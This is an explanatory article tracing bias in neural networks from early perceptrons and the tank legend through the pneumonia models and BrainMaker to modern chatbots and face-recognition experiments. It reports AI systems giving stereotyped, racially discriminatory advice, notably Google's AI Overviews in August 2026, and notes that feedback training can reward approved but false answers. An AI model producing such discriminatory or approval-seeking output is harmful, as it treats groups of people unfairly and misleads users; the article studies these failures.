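# Bias in neural networks from early research to modern language models

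## What bias means in a neural network, and how language models are trained

An artificial neural network is a computer program that derives its answers from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers have used such networks to read handwriting, recognise faces and assess loan applications. The chatbots of 2026 run on very large networks called language models, which produce text. The examples reflect accidents and injustices in the world, and a network can learn these along with what its designers intended. People usually call the result "bias". The field also uses the word for several other things, most of them harmless and one indispensable, and arguments about whether a network "is biased" often confuse these meanings.

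### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is built from artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to give one output. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) traces the design to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose 1943 neuron gave 0 or 1 depending on whether its input passed a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron later added adjustable weights and a rule for changing them after an error. Modern networks arrange many neurons in layers, with each layer feeding the next.

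Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, cite this as a much-advertised use of neural networks at the time, with about 20 facts per applicant, such as income, debts and credit history. For each past borrower the network gives a number. The training program compares it with what happened (1 for repaid, 0 for not), squares the difference and averages over all borrowers. It then repeats one step many times:

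w(t + 1) = w(t) − ε∇C(w(t))

Here w stands for all the weights, t is the step number, C is the average squared error and ε is a small step size. The gradient, ∇C, gives the rate at which the error rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation computes the gradient, working backwards from the output layer.

If an applicant's postcode helps predict the recorded outcome, training will put weight on it, whatever the reason for the connection. This is because the rule does not include any measure of relevance or fairness.

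### How developers make a language model

A language model learns by the same kind of step, with text as its examples. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the usual sequence. Developers collect a corpus, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and much of it from the web, and filter out duplicates, menus and offensive material. Then comes pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The token that really came next serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Training adjusts the weights, written Θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

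L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i and k is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account. A high probability for "Paris" after "the capital of France is" scores well. So does a high probability for a popular falsehood, wherever the corpus mostly repeats the falsehood.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers next use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on sample instructions paired with good responses. Feedback training follows, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its standard form. The model produces several responses to the same request, and people rank or compare them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response people prefer. The developers then adjust the language model towards responses that the reward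 model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In commercial systems, they repeat this process with new comparisons and updated versions of the language model. Some developers replace the human judges with another model, which is cheaper but may pass on that model's biases.

According to van Duijn and colleagues, one reason for feedback training was that early models tended to amplify extreme text and crowd out moderate views. But feedback training teaches models to give answers that people approve of, and people can approve of false answers.

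For mathematics and programming, developers now often train models with a program that checks each answer and returns a reward of +1 or −1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that work on reasoning models and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) often skips feedback training, which it calls preference tuning, and goes straight to rewards of this kind. It adds that reinforcement reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot strengthen one that never occurs. If so, pretraining determines much of the range of behaviour that later stages can select from, and a skew in the corpus still matters in a heavily tuned model. Van Duijn and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how much each stage contributes to a finished model.

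### The senses of "bias"

In the simplest technical sense, bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs, also called the bias term. Lindloff and Siegert credit the name to ADALINE, a single-layer neural network that Bernard Widrow developed in 1960. In the loan network, a neuron might approve any applicant whose total is above zero. If an applicant's weighted income and debts add up to −1, a bias term of 1.5 raises the total to 0.5, and the neuron approves the applicant. The bias term shifts the approval threshold by the same amount for every applicant and is unrelated to unfairness.

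Any program that learns from examples, including a neural network, needs an inductive bias to make predictions about new cases. Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples, a definition that Gordon and Desjardins later broadened. Suppose a bank approved applicants earning 40,000 and 60,000 and refused one earning 20,000. The rules "approve above 30,000" and "approve only people who earn exactly 40,000 or 60,000" both fit these records, but they disagree about an applicant earning 50,000. The records cannot show which rule is right, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing, such as a preference for simple rules or knowledge of how lending works.

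Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some inductive bias, but it doesn't show that any particular bias is good. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), a review of the different meanings of "bias", adds that at least one of the rules that fit the training examples gets every new case wrong.

Statisticians use "bias" for something they can measure. Imagine training the same network many times, each time on a different sample of past loans. For one particular applicant, let f be the network's prediction, g the true average outcome for applicants with the same details, and E the average over all those samples. Geman and colleagues split the expected squared error in two:

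E[(f − g)²] = (E[f] − g)² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The first part of the expected squared error is the square of the bias, which is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much predictions vary from one training sample to the next. Suppose the true repayment rate is 70%. A very small network, trained separately on three samples, predicts 49%, 50% and 51%. Its bias is 20 points, its variance is less than 1, and its expected squared error is about 401. A large network trained on the same samples predicts 40%, 70% and 100%. It has no bias, but its variance, and so its expected squared error, is 600. The biased network is therefore the better one to use.

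Geman and colleagues concluded from this trade-off that designers must build the right biases into the architecture for complex tasks, because a network flexible enough to learn almost anything needs a prohibitively large training set to reduce its variance. Mitchell had made the same point, though not about neural networks. In their own experiments on handwritten digits, network size affected the two kinds of error less clearly than the trade-off suggests, and training sets have since grown to sizes that nobody contemplated in 1992. The decomposition still holds. It also shows that statistical bias has little to do with justice, because g is the average of whatever the records contain. If the task is to predict loan officers' decisions, and the officers habitually turned down women who would have repaid, then a network with zero statistical bias will turn down women at the same rate as the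 officers did.

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the training examples and the situations in which people use the network. A common example, which Lindloff and Siegert repeat, is a face recognition program that learned mostly from white faces and is much less accurate for people of colour. A related fault is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the designers meant the network to learn. If the bank's riskiest branch happens to scan its forms with a grey border, a network that reads scanned forms can do well by detecting borders, but it will become less accurate if a new scanner removes them. Another example is the much-repeated tale of a military network that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of finding tanks. Whether a network learns a shortcut present in its training data depends partly on its inductive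 bias.

### Social bias, and where it comes from

Social bias is a systematic and unfair difference in how a system treats or describes groups of people. The definition goes back to *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996), which examined 17 computer systems. A workshop report, *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), restates that a system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair when the system denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

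Social bias has to be both systematic and unfair. A loan program that understates every applicant's income by 5% makes a systematic error, but it isn't socially biased if no group comes off worse. If a power cut wipes out one woman's application, the result is unfair to her, but it isn't social bias because the error isn't systematic.

Friedman and Nissenbaum traced such bias to three sources. Each source has a counterpart in a language model, although the examples in the workshop report are systems such as voting machines and word processors, none of which is a neural network.

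Preexisting bias comes from institutions, habits and attitudes that are older than the system. It can enter unintentionally. Friedman and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which designers unknowingly wrote software better suited to males than to females. In a language model, it enters through the corpus, for example when the text refers to most nurses as "she" and most engineers as "he".

Technical bias arises from design decisions, including attempts to put human concerns into a form a computer can process. One mechanical voting machine displayed its text well above the eye level of short people, who were more often women. A language model acquires technical bias when an automatic filter for offensive text also removes harmless writing in African American English. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this fault in such filters.

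Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, typically after its users or their society have changed. For example, American educational software that rewarded competition put pupils from more cooperative cultures at a disadvantage. A language model shows emergent bias when its developers tune it to the approval of raters in one country and people elsewhere then come to rely on it for advice about family or religion.

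The weakness of the definition is the word "unfairly", because someone has to decide what is fair. *AI biases as asymmetries* leaves that judgement out of its definition. It counts any breach of a relevant standard of symmetry as a bias, and only then considers whether the breach is acceptable. Lindloff and Siegert raise a different objection, that equal treatment is not the same as fairness. A single curriculum for all children, even if based on perfectly representative data, would still fail a child with a disability. They would ask whether a distinction rests on grounds relevant to the task. This is close to Friedman and Nissenbaum's test of "inappropriate" grounds, and it still requires someone to decide what is fair. The symmetry definition is useful for sorting technical cases, but it is so broad that it includes a loaded coin. For complaints about how systems treat people, the older,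 narrower definition fits better, provided that whoever applies it says which standard of fairness they are using.

### Reliable answers and fair ones

Whether a user should believe a chatbot is a separate question from whether the chatbot is fair. A source is epistemically reliable if its answers are usually true, carry the right degree of confidence, and can be checked. This idea draws on *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a trustworthy source as one that can serve as a reliable source of knowledge. Marchal, Chan and colleagues follow reliabilism, a philosophical tradition they trace to Alvin Goldman's work of 1979. On this view, a system's outputs are justified if they are reliably true, even if the system understands nothing.

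Each part of the definition adds a separate requirement. A source that is right most of the time can still mislead by sounding equally sure when it is wrong, so its confidence has to match its accuracy, a property called calibration. Checking matters because even a good source sometimes fails. Marchal and colleagues want a system to lay out the evidence behind a conclusion and state when that conclusion would no longer hold. Current models fall short on both calibration and checkability, because they tend to be overconfident and the reasoning they display can be a plausible justification for an answer that was already fixed.

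Bias and unreliability are different faults, though they overlap. Pretraining rewards probable text, so an answer based on a stereotype can sound as fluent and confident as a correct one. An accurate system can also be unfair. *AI biases as asymmetries* describes COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending (not a neural network), which had similar overall accuracy for black and white defendants but wrongly flagged black defendants as future offenders more often. A model could also be wrong equally often about everyone, which would make it even-handed but useless. Making a model more reliable therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be less biased, or the reverse.

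### Is the problem older than language models?

People who say that it is may mean any of several things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the rest.

The most basic question is whether neural networks built before language models showed dataset bias, shortcuts or social bias. Voting machines and COMPAS, however unfair, are not evidence on this question because neither learned the way a neural network does.

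If early networks did show these faults, a common cause with modern language models is plausible, because the loan network of the 1980s and a chatbot were both trained by repeatedly making small changes to weights to reduce error on examples. But similar faults can have different causes, and telling them apart takes experiments that vary the training data or the training method.

Language models can have faults that earlier networks could not, because they write at length on any subject, for very large numbers of people, and often after a stage of training that rewards those people's approval. The loan network, by contrast, gave one number about one applicant, and nobody trained it to please the person reading the number.

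## Reported cases, from the 1960s tank story to modern chatbots

People who argue that bias in neural networks is an old problem usually begin with a reported case of a network going wrong. Some of these cases are supported by published data and named witnesses, others are hearsay, and a few well-known ones did not involve a neural network at all.

### The tank detector and the Bach chorales

In the usual version of the most popular case, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well on photographs held back from training, but no better than guessing on a new batch. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. If this had happened, it would be a clear example of a shortcut from the first years of neural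 networks.

The events in the tank story probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen gathered versions of the story going back to the early 1990s and searched for their source. The closest match is a project at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963, which Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall described in a 1964 paper. They designed a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, using layers of threshold units much like McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. The system had the structure of a neural network, but its designers calculated the weights by statistical methods instead of correcting them step by step after errors.

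Kanal recalled in 1991 that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither he nor the 1964 paper mentioned a failure. The failure in the story would also have been hard to produce, because the team's preliminary studies used a filter that removes an image's overall brightness. Branwen adds that the photographs seem to have been taken from too low an altitude to show clouds, and in similar lighting.

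The weather may have entered the story through a question from the audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a net that could detect tanks. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, so the net might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Fredkin did not say that anyone had tested his suggestion. Branwen thinks the talk was about Kanal and Randall's project, that listeners later repeated the question as if it were a finding, and that secrecy kept anyone from correcting them. This is plausible but unproven. Fredkin named neither the speaker nor the project, and the "random net" he remembered, which learned by training, is not quite what Kanal and Randall built.

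Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI research, gave the tank story its lasting form in 1992. He and his brother Stuart introduced it as a "legend" in an article that year. He also told it in almost the same words in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, published the same year, but without calling it a legend. Later writers either cite Dreyfus or give no source.

Branwen calls the story a legend mainly because its source is missing and nearly every detail changes between tellings. The events take place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. Instead of tanks, the network detects clouds, shadows, trees or the way a laboratory developed the film. One man remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. The story is therefore not evidence that any network ever learned to detect the weather. If Fredkin's memory is right,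 however, researchers were already worrying about shortcuts in the early 1960s.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a better-attested story in a 2011 video. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell scores of Bach's chorales from scores of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that in a lower corner of each page, one set had single whole notes where the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked the data and confirmed that the perceptron had been using this difference.

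Minsky found this shortcut himself, and the friend who owned the machine confirmed it. But the account is a recollection from decades later, with no date, no name for the friend and no published paper. In the same video Minsky also told the tank story, this time blaming the film development, but he offered no first-hand knowledge of it. The chorale account is fair evidence that one early perceptron learned a shortcut, though the shortcut had nothing to do with social bias.

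Retellings have also misdescribed ordinary programs as neural networks. In 2017 the blogger Alexander Harrowell followed the tank story with one about a neural network at St Thomas', a London medical school, which had supposedly learned that the school's successful students were usually white. He apparently meant St George's Hospital Medical School, which in the 1980s screened applicants for interview with a computer program that was not a neural network. Its developer had set its scoring to reproduce the decisions of earlier human selectors, and in 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that it marked down women and applicants with non-European names. The case is among the best-documented early examples of a computer reproducing human prejudice, but like the voting machines and COMPAS, it is evidence about software in general rather than neural networks in particular.

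### BrainMaker and the Chicago police

In July 1994, Chicago's police superintendent announced that a neural network program called BrainMaker would identify officers who needed more oversight, training or counselling, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shielded from Justice* (1998). In *Predicting Police Misconduct With a Neural Network Program*, Burke (1995) described how the network compared the records of officers the department had discharged with those of officers it had not, found patterns in the discharged group, and looked for the same patterns among serving officers.

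The discharged group was small, with nearly 200 officers who had lost their jobs or resigned under investigation, according to Helmore (1996) in *Neural nets make Chicago blues see red*. The inputs included traffic accidents, lost badges and weapons, sick leave and insubordination, as well as age, race and sex. The network flagged 91 officers from a force of 12,500, and about half of those 91 were already in counselling. The head of internal affairs said he was "very pleased". But the overlap with counselling shows only that the network often agreed with the department's supervisors. None of the accounts describes a check on whether the other flagged officers went on to misbehave.

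The training records had a serious weakness, because they showed which officers the department had got rid of rather than which had mistreated the public. Human Rights Watch cites seven officers from one Chicago district, later indicted, who had drawn 93 complaints between them, of which the department had upheld two. A sergeant also told the organisation that most dismissals were for drugs or corruption and very few for excessive force. If so, a network trained on dismissals would have missed many violent officers. Race was among the network's inputs, so if the department had dismissed black officers more readily than white officers for the same conduct, the network could have learned that pattern too.

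Like the loan network in the previous section, BrainMaker could reproduce the prejudices of the people whose decisions it learned from. Its vendor saw no such danger. California Scientific's *Neural Network Red-Flags Police Officers With Potential For Misconduct* states that the program "cannot be accused of being subjective and personally biased", since software has no personal grudges. That is true, but it doesn't prevent software from learning bias. By the vendor's own account, the department also reviewed the results by hand and removed officers it considered anomalies, so human judgement affected both what the program learned and how its results were used.

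Hudson (2016), in *Forecasting officer ‘aggression’ technique can be template for performance and training*, reported that the department started the BrainMaker program partly because the police union, the Fraternal Order of Police, had called human supervisors arbitrary and subjective. The union also opposed the software, calling it Orwellian and objecting that it was too intrusive and could not judge the nuances of police work. Internal affairs responded that the network would only assist supervisors and that nobody would face discipline because of it, but the department dropped the program after about two years.

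BrainMaker used a questionable record of past decisions and took race as an input, both of which can lead to social bias, but nobody ever showed that it treated any group of officers worse than another. None of these accounts breaks down the 91 names by race or sex, and the objections they report were about privacy and crude judgement. Such a breakdown may no longer be possible. Human Rights Watch learned that the system had produced reports every three months from early 1995 to mid-1996, and that the reports were missing by 1998. Lawyers for people alleging police abuse claimed that a sergeant had deleted the lists after the lawyers began asking for them.

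### The pneumonia models

The best-documented early case comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether computer models could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. They included a neural network, a program that learned readable rules, and logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight. Each method learned from 9,847 of the patients, using 46 facts about each, such as age, temperature and asthma. The researchers tested the resulting models on the other 4,352 patients by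 counting the deaths among those each model predicted to be at lowest risk. The models' error rates were all within 1% of one another, whether this group was the safest tenth of patients or the safest 60%.

On another measure the neural networks came out ahead. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, looked back on the project and gave its results as AUC scores. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived:

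AUC = P(risk of a patient who died > risk of a patient who survived)

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. On the set of 14,199 patients, logistic regression scored 0.843 and the network scored only about 0.02 higher.

The project decided against recommending the network for use on patients because one of the rule learner's rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

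Suppose that pneumonia kills 11% of patients overall, 5% of asthmatics in intensive care and 25% of asthmatics who stay at home. Almost all the asthmatics in the records were treated in intensive care. A model that fits those records perfectly will rate asthmatics as low-risk, and a hospital that relies on it will send them home, where 25% will die. This is dataset bias, because the model learns from patients whom doctors have already treated and the hospital uses it to decide whom to treat. Testing on held-back patients does not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care, so the AUC scores did not show whether the models were safe.

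Caruana and colleagues list several ways the network's designers could have dealt with the asthma pattern, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and fixing it there took a change to one weight. But the project's researchers worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. A doctor can look for such patterns in a set of rules or a short list of weights, but nobody could do so in a neural network of the 1990s, so the researchers chose logistic regression.

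No one appears to have checked directly whether the network had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it "certainly" had, but in a talk two years later, Caruana (2017) said "probably". "Probably" is the better word because the claim is an inference. The pattern was strong enough for two simpler methods to pick up, so a network that can fit more complicated patterns is unlikely to have missed it.

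The worry about unnoticed patterns turned out to be reasonable. Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the same 14,199 patients using a newer kind of model that is not a neural network. It adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient, plus a few terms for pairs of facts, so a doctor can inspect every curve. It scored 0.857, better than logistic regression. It found the asthma pattern again and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer than others. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, because such patients may get earlier and more extensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list and states the belief that the 1990s network had learned these patterns too. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule learner had produced no rules about them.

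Branwen accepts that dataset bias is real but doubts that it is a serious or common problem in practice. If it were, he argues, critics could point to plenty of ruined systems and would not need a fictional story about tanks. His argument assumes that people notice such failures. In the pneumonia project, doctors and computer scientists were looking for dangerous patterns and had a readable model alongside the network to help them, yet several probable ones went unnoticed for about twenty years. Few organisations look as hard, so a shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that the failures are rare.

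### From photo labels to chatbots

After 2012, neural networks moved into products used by very large numbers of people, and reports of failures multiplied. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a black software developer, found that a neural network in Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. Commentators usually blame a lack of dark-skinned faces in the training photographs. Later experiments on faces make this plausible, but Alciné's screenshots show only the labels, not what caused them.

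Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had built software to score job applicants, using ten years of CVs that came mostly from men. According to people familiar with the project, the software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon abandoned it. The case is well known, but it should not count as evidence about neural networks, because Reuters did not say whether the software used one or something much simpler.

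Perspective is a tool that scores online comments for rudeness. Mendon-Plasek (2020), in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, describes how its developers at Google and its sister company Jigsaw trained a neural network on more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments that paid workers had rated from "very healthy" to "very toxic". After the tool's release in 2017, words such as "woman", "black" and "gay" were found to raise a comment's toxicity score. The developers attributed this to the words appearing unusually often in abusive comments, which had led the network to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse. They added harmless comments containing the same words and retrained the network, which reduced the problem. This result gives their explanation more support than most explanations of reported cases have.

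In February 2024, users asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of historical figures, and it drew America's Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. AllSides' *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) suggests that this was possibly an overcorrection for older racial biases in AI. Google replied that generating a wide range of people is "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". A day later, the company stopped Gemini from generating images of people until it could release an improved version, according to AllSides' *Google pauses Gemini AI image generator after it created inaccurate historical pictures* (2024).

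Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company had always tried to give users "helpful, accurate, and unbiased information" (Fortune, 2024). Gemini's pictures of German soldiers from 1943 fit one idea of being unbiased, because they showed a racially diverse group, but they were historically inaccurate. An outsider cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the fault lay in the training of Gemini, which is a neural network, or in instructions that Google's software added to users' requests.

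### The "I'm alone with" searches of August 2026

The most recent widely reported case shows how hard it is to learn more about a failure than that it happened. In August 2026, users found that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google places above its search results, responded differently to "I'm alone with a…" depending on the nationality that completed the sentence. On 20 August, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) confirmed this with its own tests. For "an African", the summary mentioned locking the door and calling the emergency services.

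*Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) collects further examples. The advice for a Briton was to make a cup of tea. The summary for an Italian mentioned "charm" and lively conversation, while the one for an Algerian included a question about whether the user felt in danger and phone numbers for the police. Google admitted the results were "not what they should be" and said the problem was not specific to any one group.

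Several unconnected people got such answers, and Google accepted that they were genuine, so the failure certainly happened. Its pattern is much less clear, because testers who used different languages on different days got different answers. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026), a search engine researcher in Montreal, reproduced a hostile answer about Muslims but found nothing similar for Christians or Hindus. A week later, Capoccia (2026) reported in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* that the fact-checking site Facta had run tests in Italian on about 45 nationalities, as well as religions and skin colours. In those tests, the warning appeared for Christians but not for Muslims.

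| Testers | Language and date | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangermann and Christian | English, by 20 August | African, Indian | British |
| Mitra | English, 20 August | Muslim | Christian, Hindu |
| Capoccia | Italian, 26–27 August | Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian, Albanian, Christian, white | Indian, Chinese, German, Norwegian, Muslim, Hindu, black |

Mitra thinks that the answers almost certainly varied by user, location and time. Google may also have been drawing at random from the model's possible answers instead of always showing the most likely one, in which case the same person could get two different replies. Users are also more likely to post screenshots of alarming answers than of dull ones. When someone typed "a Haitian", for example, the summary stated that nationality makes no difference. Nobody knows how many people saw answers like that one, so the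 screenshots can't be used to estimate how often AI Overviews treated a group unfairly.

Calculating a rate requires a test with a fixed list of inputs and a count of all the answers, including the unremarkable ones. Facta's list of 45 nationalities was a step toward such a test. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables »* (2026) described a larger effort, the StereoTales study by the AI testing company Giskard, which examined 23 models in ten languages and found harmful associations in them.

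There are also at least two explanations of the cause. Researchers whom Hajdari cites blame the training text, because a model is liable to repeat a stereotype that recurs often enough there. Google instead told reporters that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026). The flag would explain why a harmless sentence produced emergency numbers, and why "someone from Virginia Beach" still produced them after Google had corrected the answers about nationalities, but it would not explain why the answer about a Briton mentioned tea.

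Hajdari also reports tests by the French technology site Next that lend some support to the training-text explanation. ChatGPT and Claude, which come from other companies, also answered more favourably about Western nationalities than about several African ones, and all three chatbots described Roma people as dangerous. But Next had to turn the statement into a question before ChatGPT and Claude would give a comparable answer, so the comparison with Google's search summaries is loose. Both explanations may be partly right. Only Google could separate them for AI Overviews, by switching off the safety flag or retraining the model on different text and then running the same searches again.

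## Experiments on image networks since 1991

Researchers who build their own network can change its training data and repeat the test to see whether the fault changes too, which the outsiders who tested Google's search summaries could not do. O'Toole, Deffenbacher and two colleagues did this with photographs of faces in *Simulating the “other-race effect” as a problem in perceptual learning* (1991). They wanted to explain why people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races. One possible explanation was practice, since most people grow up seeing mostly faces of their own race. This is hard to test on people, because groups who grew up seeing different faces usually also differ in culture and in other ways. Those differences don't affect a network, which learns only from the images that the experimenters choose.

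### The face network of 1991

O'Toole and colleagues started with 319 photographs of young Caucasian and Japanese adults without beards or glasses. They lined up the eyes and cropped out the clothing. Each photograph was 151 pixels wide and 225 pixels high, so the computer stored it as a list of 33,975 numbers.

They used a linear autoassociative network, a very simple neural network that tries to reproduce whatever face it receives. Each output pixel is a weighted sum of all the input pixels. The weights form a large table, or matrix, called A. In its basic form, A is a sum over the training faces:

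A = Σ fᵢ fᵢᵀ

Here fᵢfᵢᵀ is a table of the products of every pixel in face i with every pixel in the same face. To recall a face, the network multiplies it by the matrix, which gives a reconstruction, f̂:

f̂ = A f

Reconstructions from this sum are poor, because similar faces blur together. The researchers therefore corrected the matrix with the Widrow-Hoff rule, named partly after the Bernard Widrow who developed ADALINE. In its usual form, the rule takes one training face at a time and changes the weights as follows:

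A(t + 1) = A(t) + γ (fᵢ − A(t) fᵢ) fᵢᵀ

The expression in brackets is the difference between the face and its reconstruction, and γ is a step size that shrinks during training. This is the same kind of step that trained the loan network, but here the error is the squared difference between the face and its reconstruction.

The researchers trained one network on 95 Caucasian and 5 Japanese faces, and another on 95 Japanese and 5 Caucasian faces. They scored each reconstruction by its cosine with the original, which is 1 for a perfect copy. Both networks reproduced their training faces almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98. With new faces, each did better on the race that made up most of its training set.

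The researchers then took 50 new faces of each race and compared every reconstruction with every other reconstruction of the same race. In both networks, the reconstructions of minority faces were more alike than those of majority faces. This resembles the old complaint that people of another race "all look alike". The 95:5 mix was arbitrary. A 75:25 mix also gave worse reconstructions of new minority faces than of new majority faces, but the gap was smaller.

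Exchanging the majority and the minority moved the advantage to the new majority, so the training mix must have caused it. If Caucasian faces were simply easier to reconstruct or better photographed, both networks would have reconstructed them more accurately than the other faces.

### How a skewed mix makes faces alike

Suppose a face consists of just two numbers, eye spacing and nose length, each measured from some standard value. Northerners all score 0 for nose length and either 2 or −2 for eye spacing. Southerners all score 1 for eye spacing, and equal numbers of them score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for nose length.

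When a network is trained on 95 northerners and 5 southerners, the matrix entry for eye spacing is 95 × 2² + 5 × 1² = 385. The entry for nose length is 2² + 1² + 0² + 1² + 2² = 10, and the other two entries are 0. If the network can keep only one measurement, it does best by keeping eye spacing, which has the larger total. The northern faces (2, 0) and (−2, 0) come back unchanged. The southern faces (1, 2) and (1, −2) both come back as (1, 0), so the difference between them is lost.

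With 5 northerners and 95 southerners, the total for eye spacing falls to 115 and the total for nose length rises to 190. The network now keeps nose length and outputs (0, 0) for every northern face. Only the number of each kind of face has changed.

The 1991 network could hold many measurements, not just one, so its minority faces came out more alike but not identical. These measurements, called eigenvectors, were patterns across the whole image rather than single features such as nose length. Displayed as pictures, they looked like blurred faces that somewhat resembled the majority race.

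### The recognition test that showed no race effect

A network might reconstruct a face poorly and still recognise it, so O'Toole and colleagues tested whether the networks could tell the 100 faces they had trained on from 120 new ones. A face counted as recognised if the cosine between the original and its reconstruction was above a threshold. Both networks were almost perfect when they used all the eigenvectors. When the researchers made the task harder by keeping fewer eigenvectors, faces of the majority race still had no advantage.

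They suggested two reasons. The first was that there were only five minority faces to remember. The second was that race was probably the largest difference among the photographs, so even the first few eigenvectors would capture it. A few faces may be easy to remember because they are unusual.

The race effect appeared once the researchers separated long experience from recent memory. They trained a second matrix on 40 Caucasian and 40 Japanese faces to represent faces that a person had just studied. They then combined this short-term memory, with a weight of 0.25, with the mostly Caucasian matrix, which served as long-term memory and had a weight of 0.75. The combined system had more trouble recognising the Japanese faces it had studied than the Caucasian ones. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reconstruction because the weights were arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledged,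 and there were too few Japanese photographs to run the test the other way round.

Haque and Cottrell (2005), in *Modeling the Other-race Advantage with PCA*, ran the missing test and added a balanced one. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method rather than a neural network, but simple networks can learn the same features. Their program learned 20 features from one set of faces. It was then shown ten new faces of each race and tested on picking them out of a group of 40. Haque and Cottrell repeated this 50 times with different random choices of faces. The table gives the difference between the races in d′, which measures how well a system separates familiar faces from new ones and is 0 for guessing.

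| Faces used to learn the features | d′ for Caucasian faces minus d′ for Asian faces |
|---|---|
| 44 Caucasian, 4 Asian | +0.58 |
| 4 Caucasian, 44 Asian | −0.73 |
| 24 of each | +0.30, not statistically significant |

Recognition therefore also favoured whichever race was in the majority. The balanced result could easily be due to chance, but this does not prove that balance removes the difference completely.

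A skewed training mix can help or harm the minority, depending on the learner's inductive bias. In *Face recognition algorithms and the other-race effect* (2002), Nicholas Furl, Jonathon Phillips and Alice O'Toole compared several kinds of face recognition program, mostly statistical methods rather than neural networks. The other-race effect appeared only in programs whose training had reshaped the features they used to tell people apart. Programs that only encoded their training faces as efficiently as possible recognised the minority faces better than the majority faces, which fits the failed recognition test of 1991.

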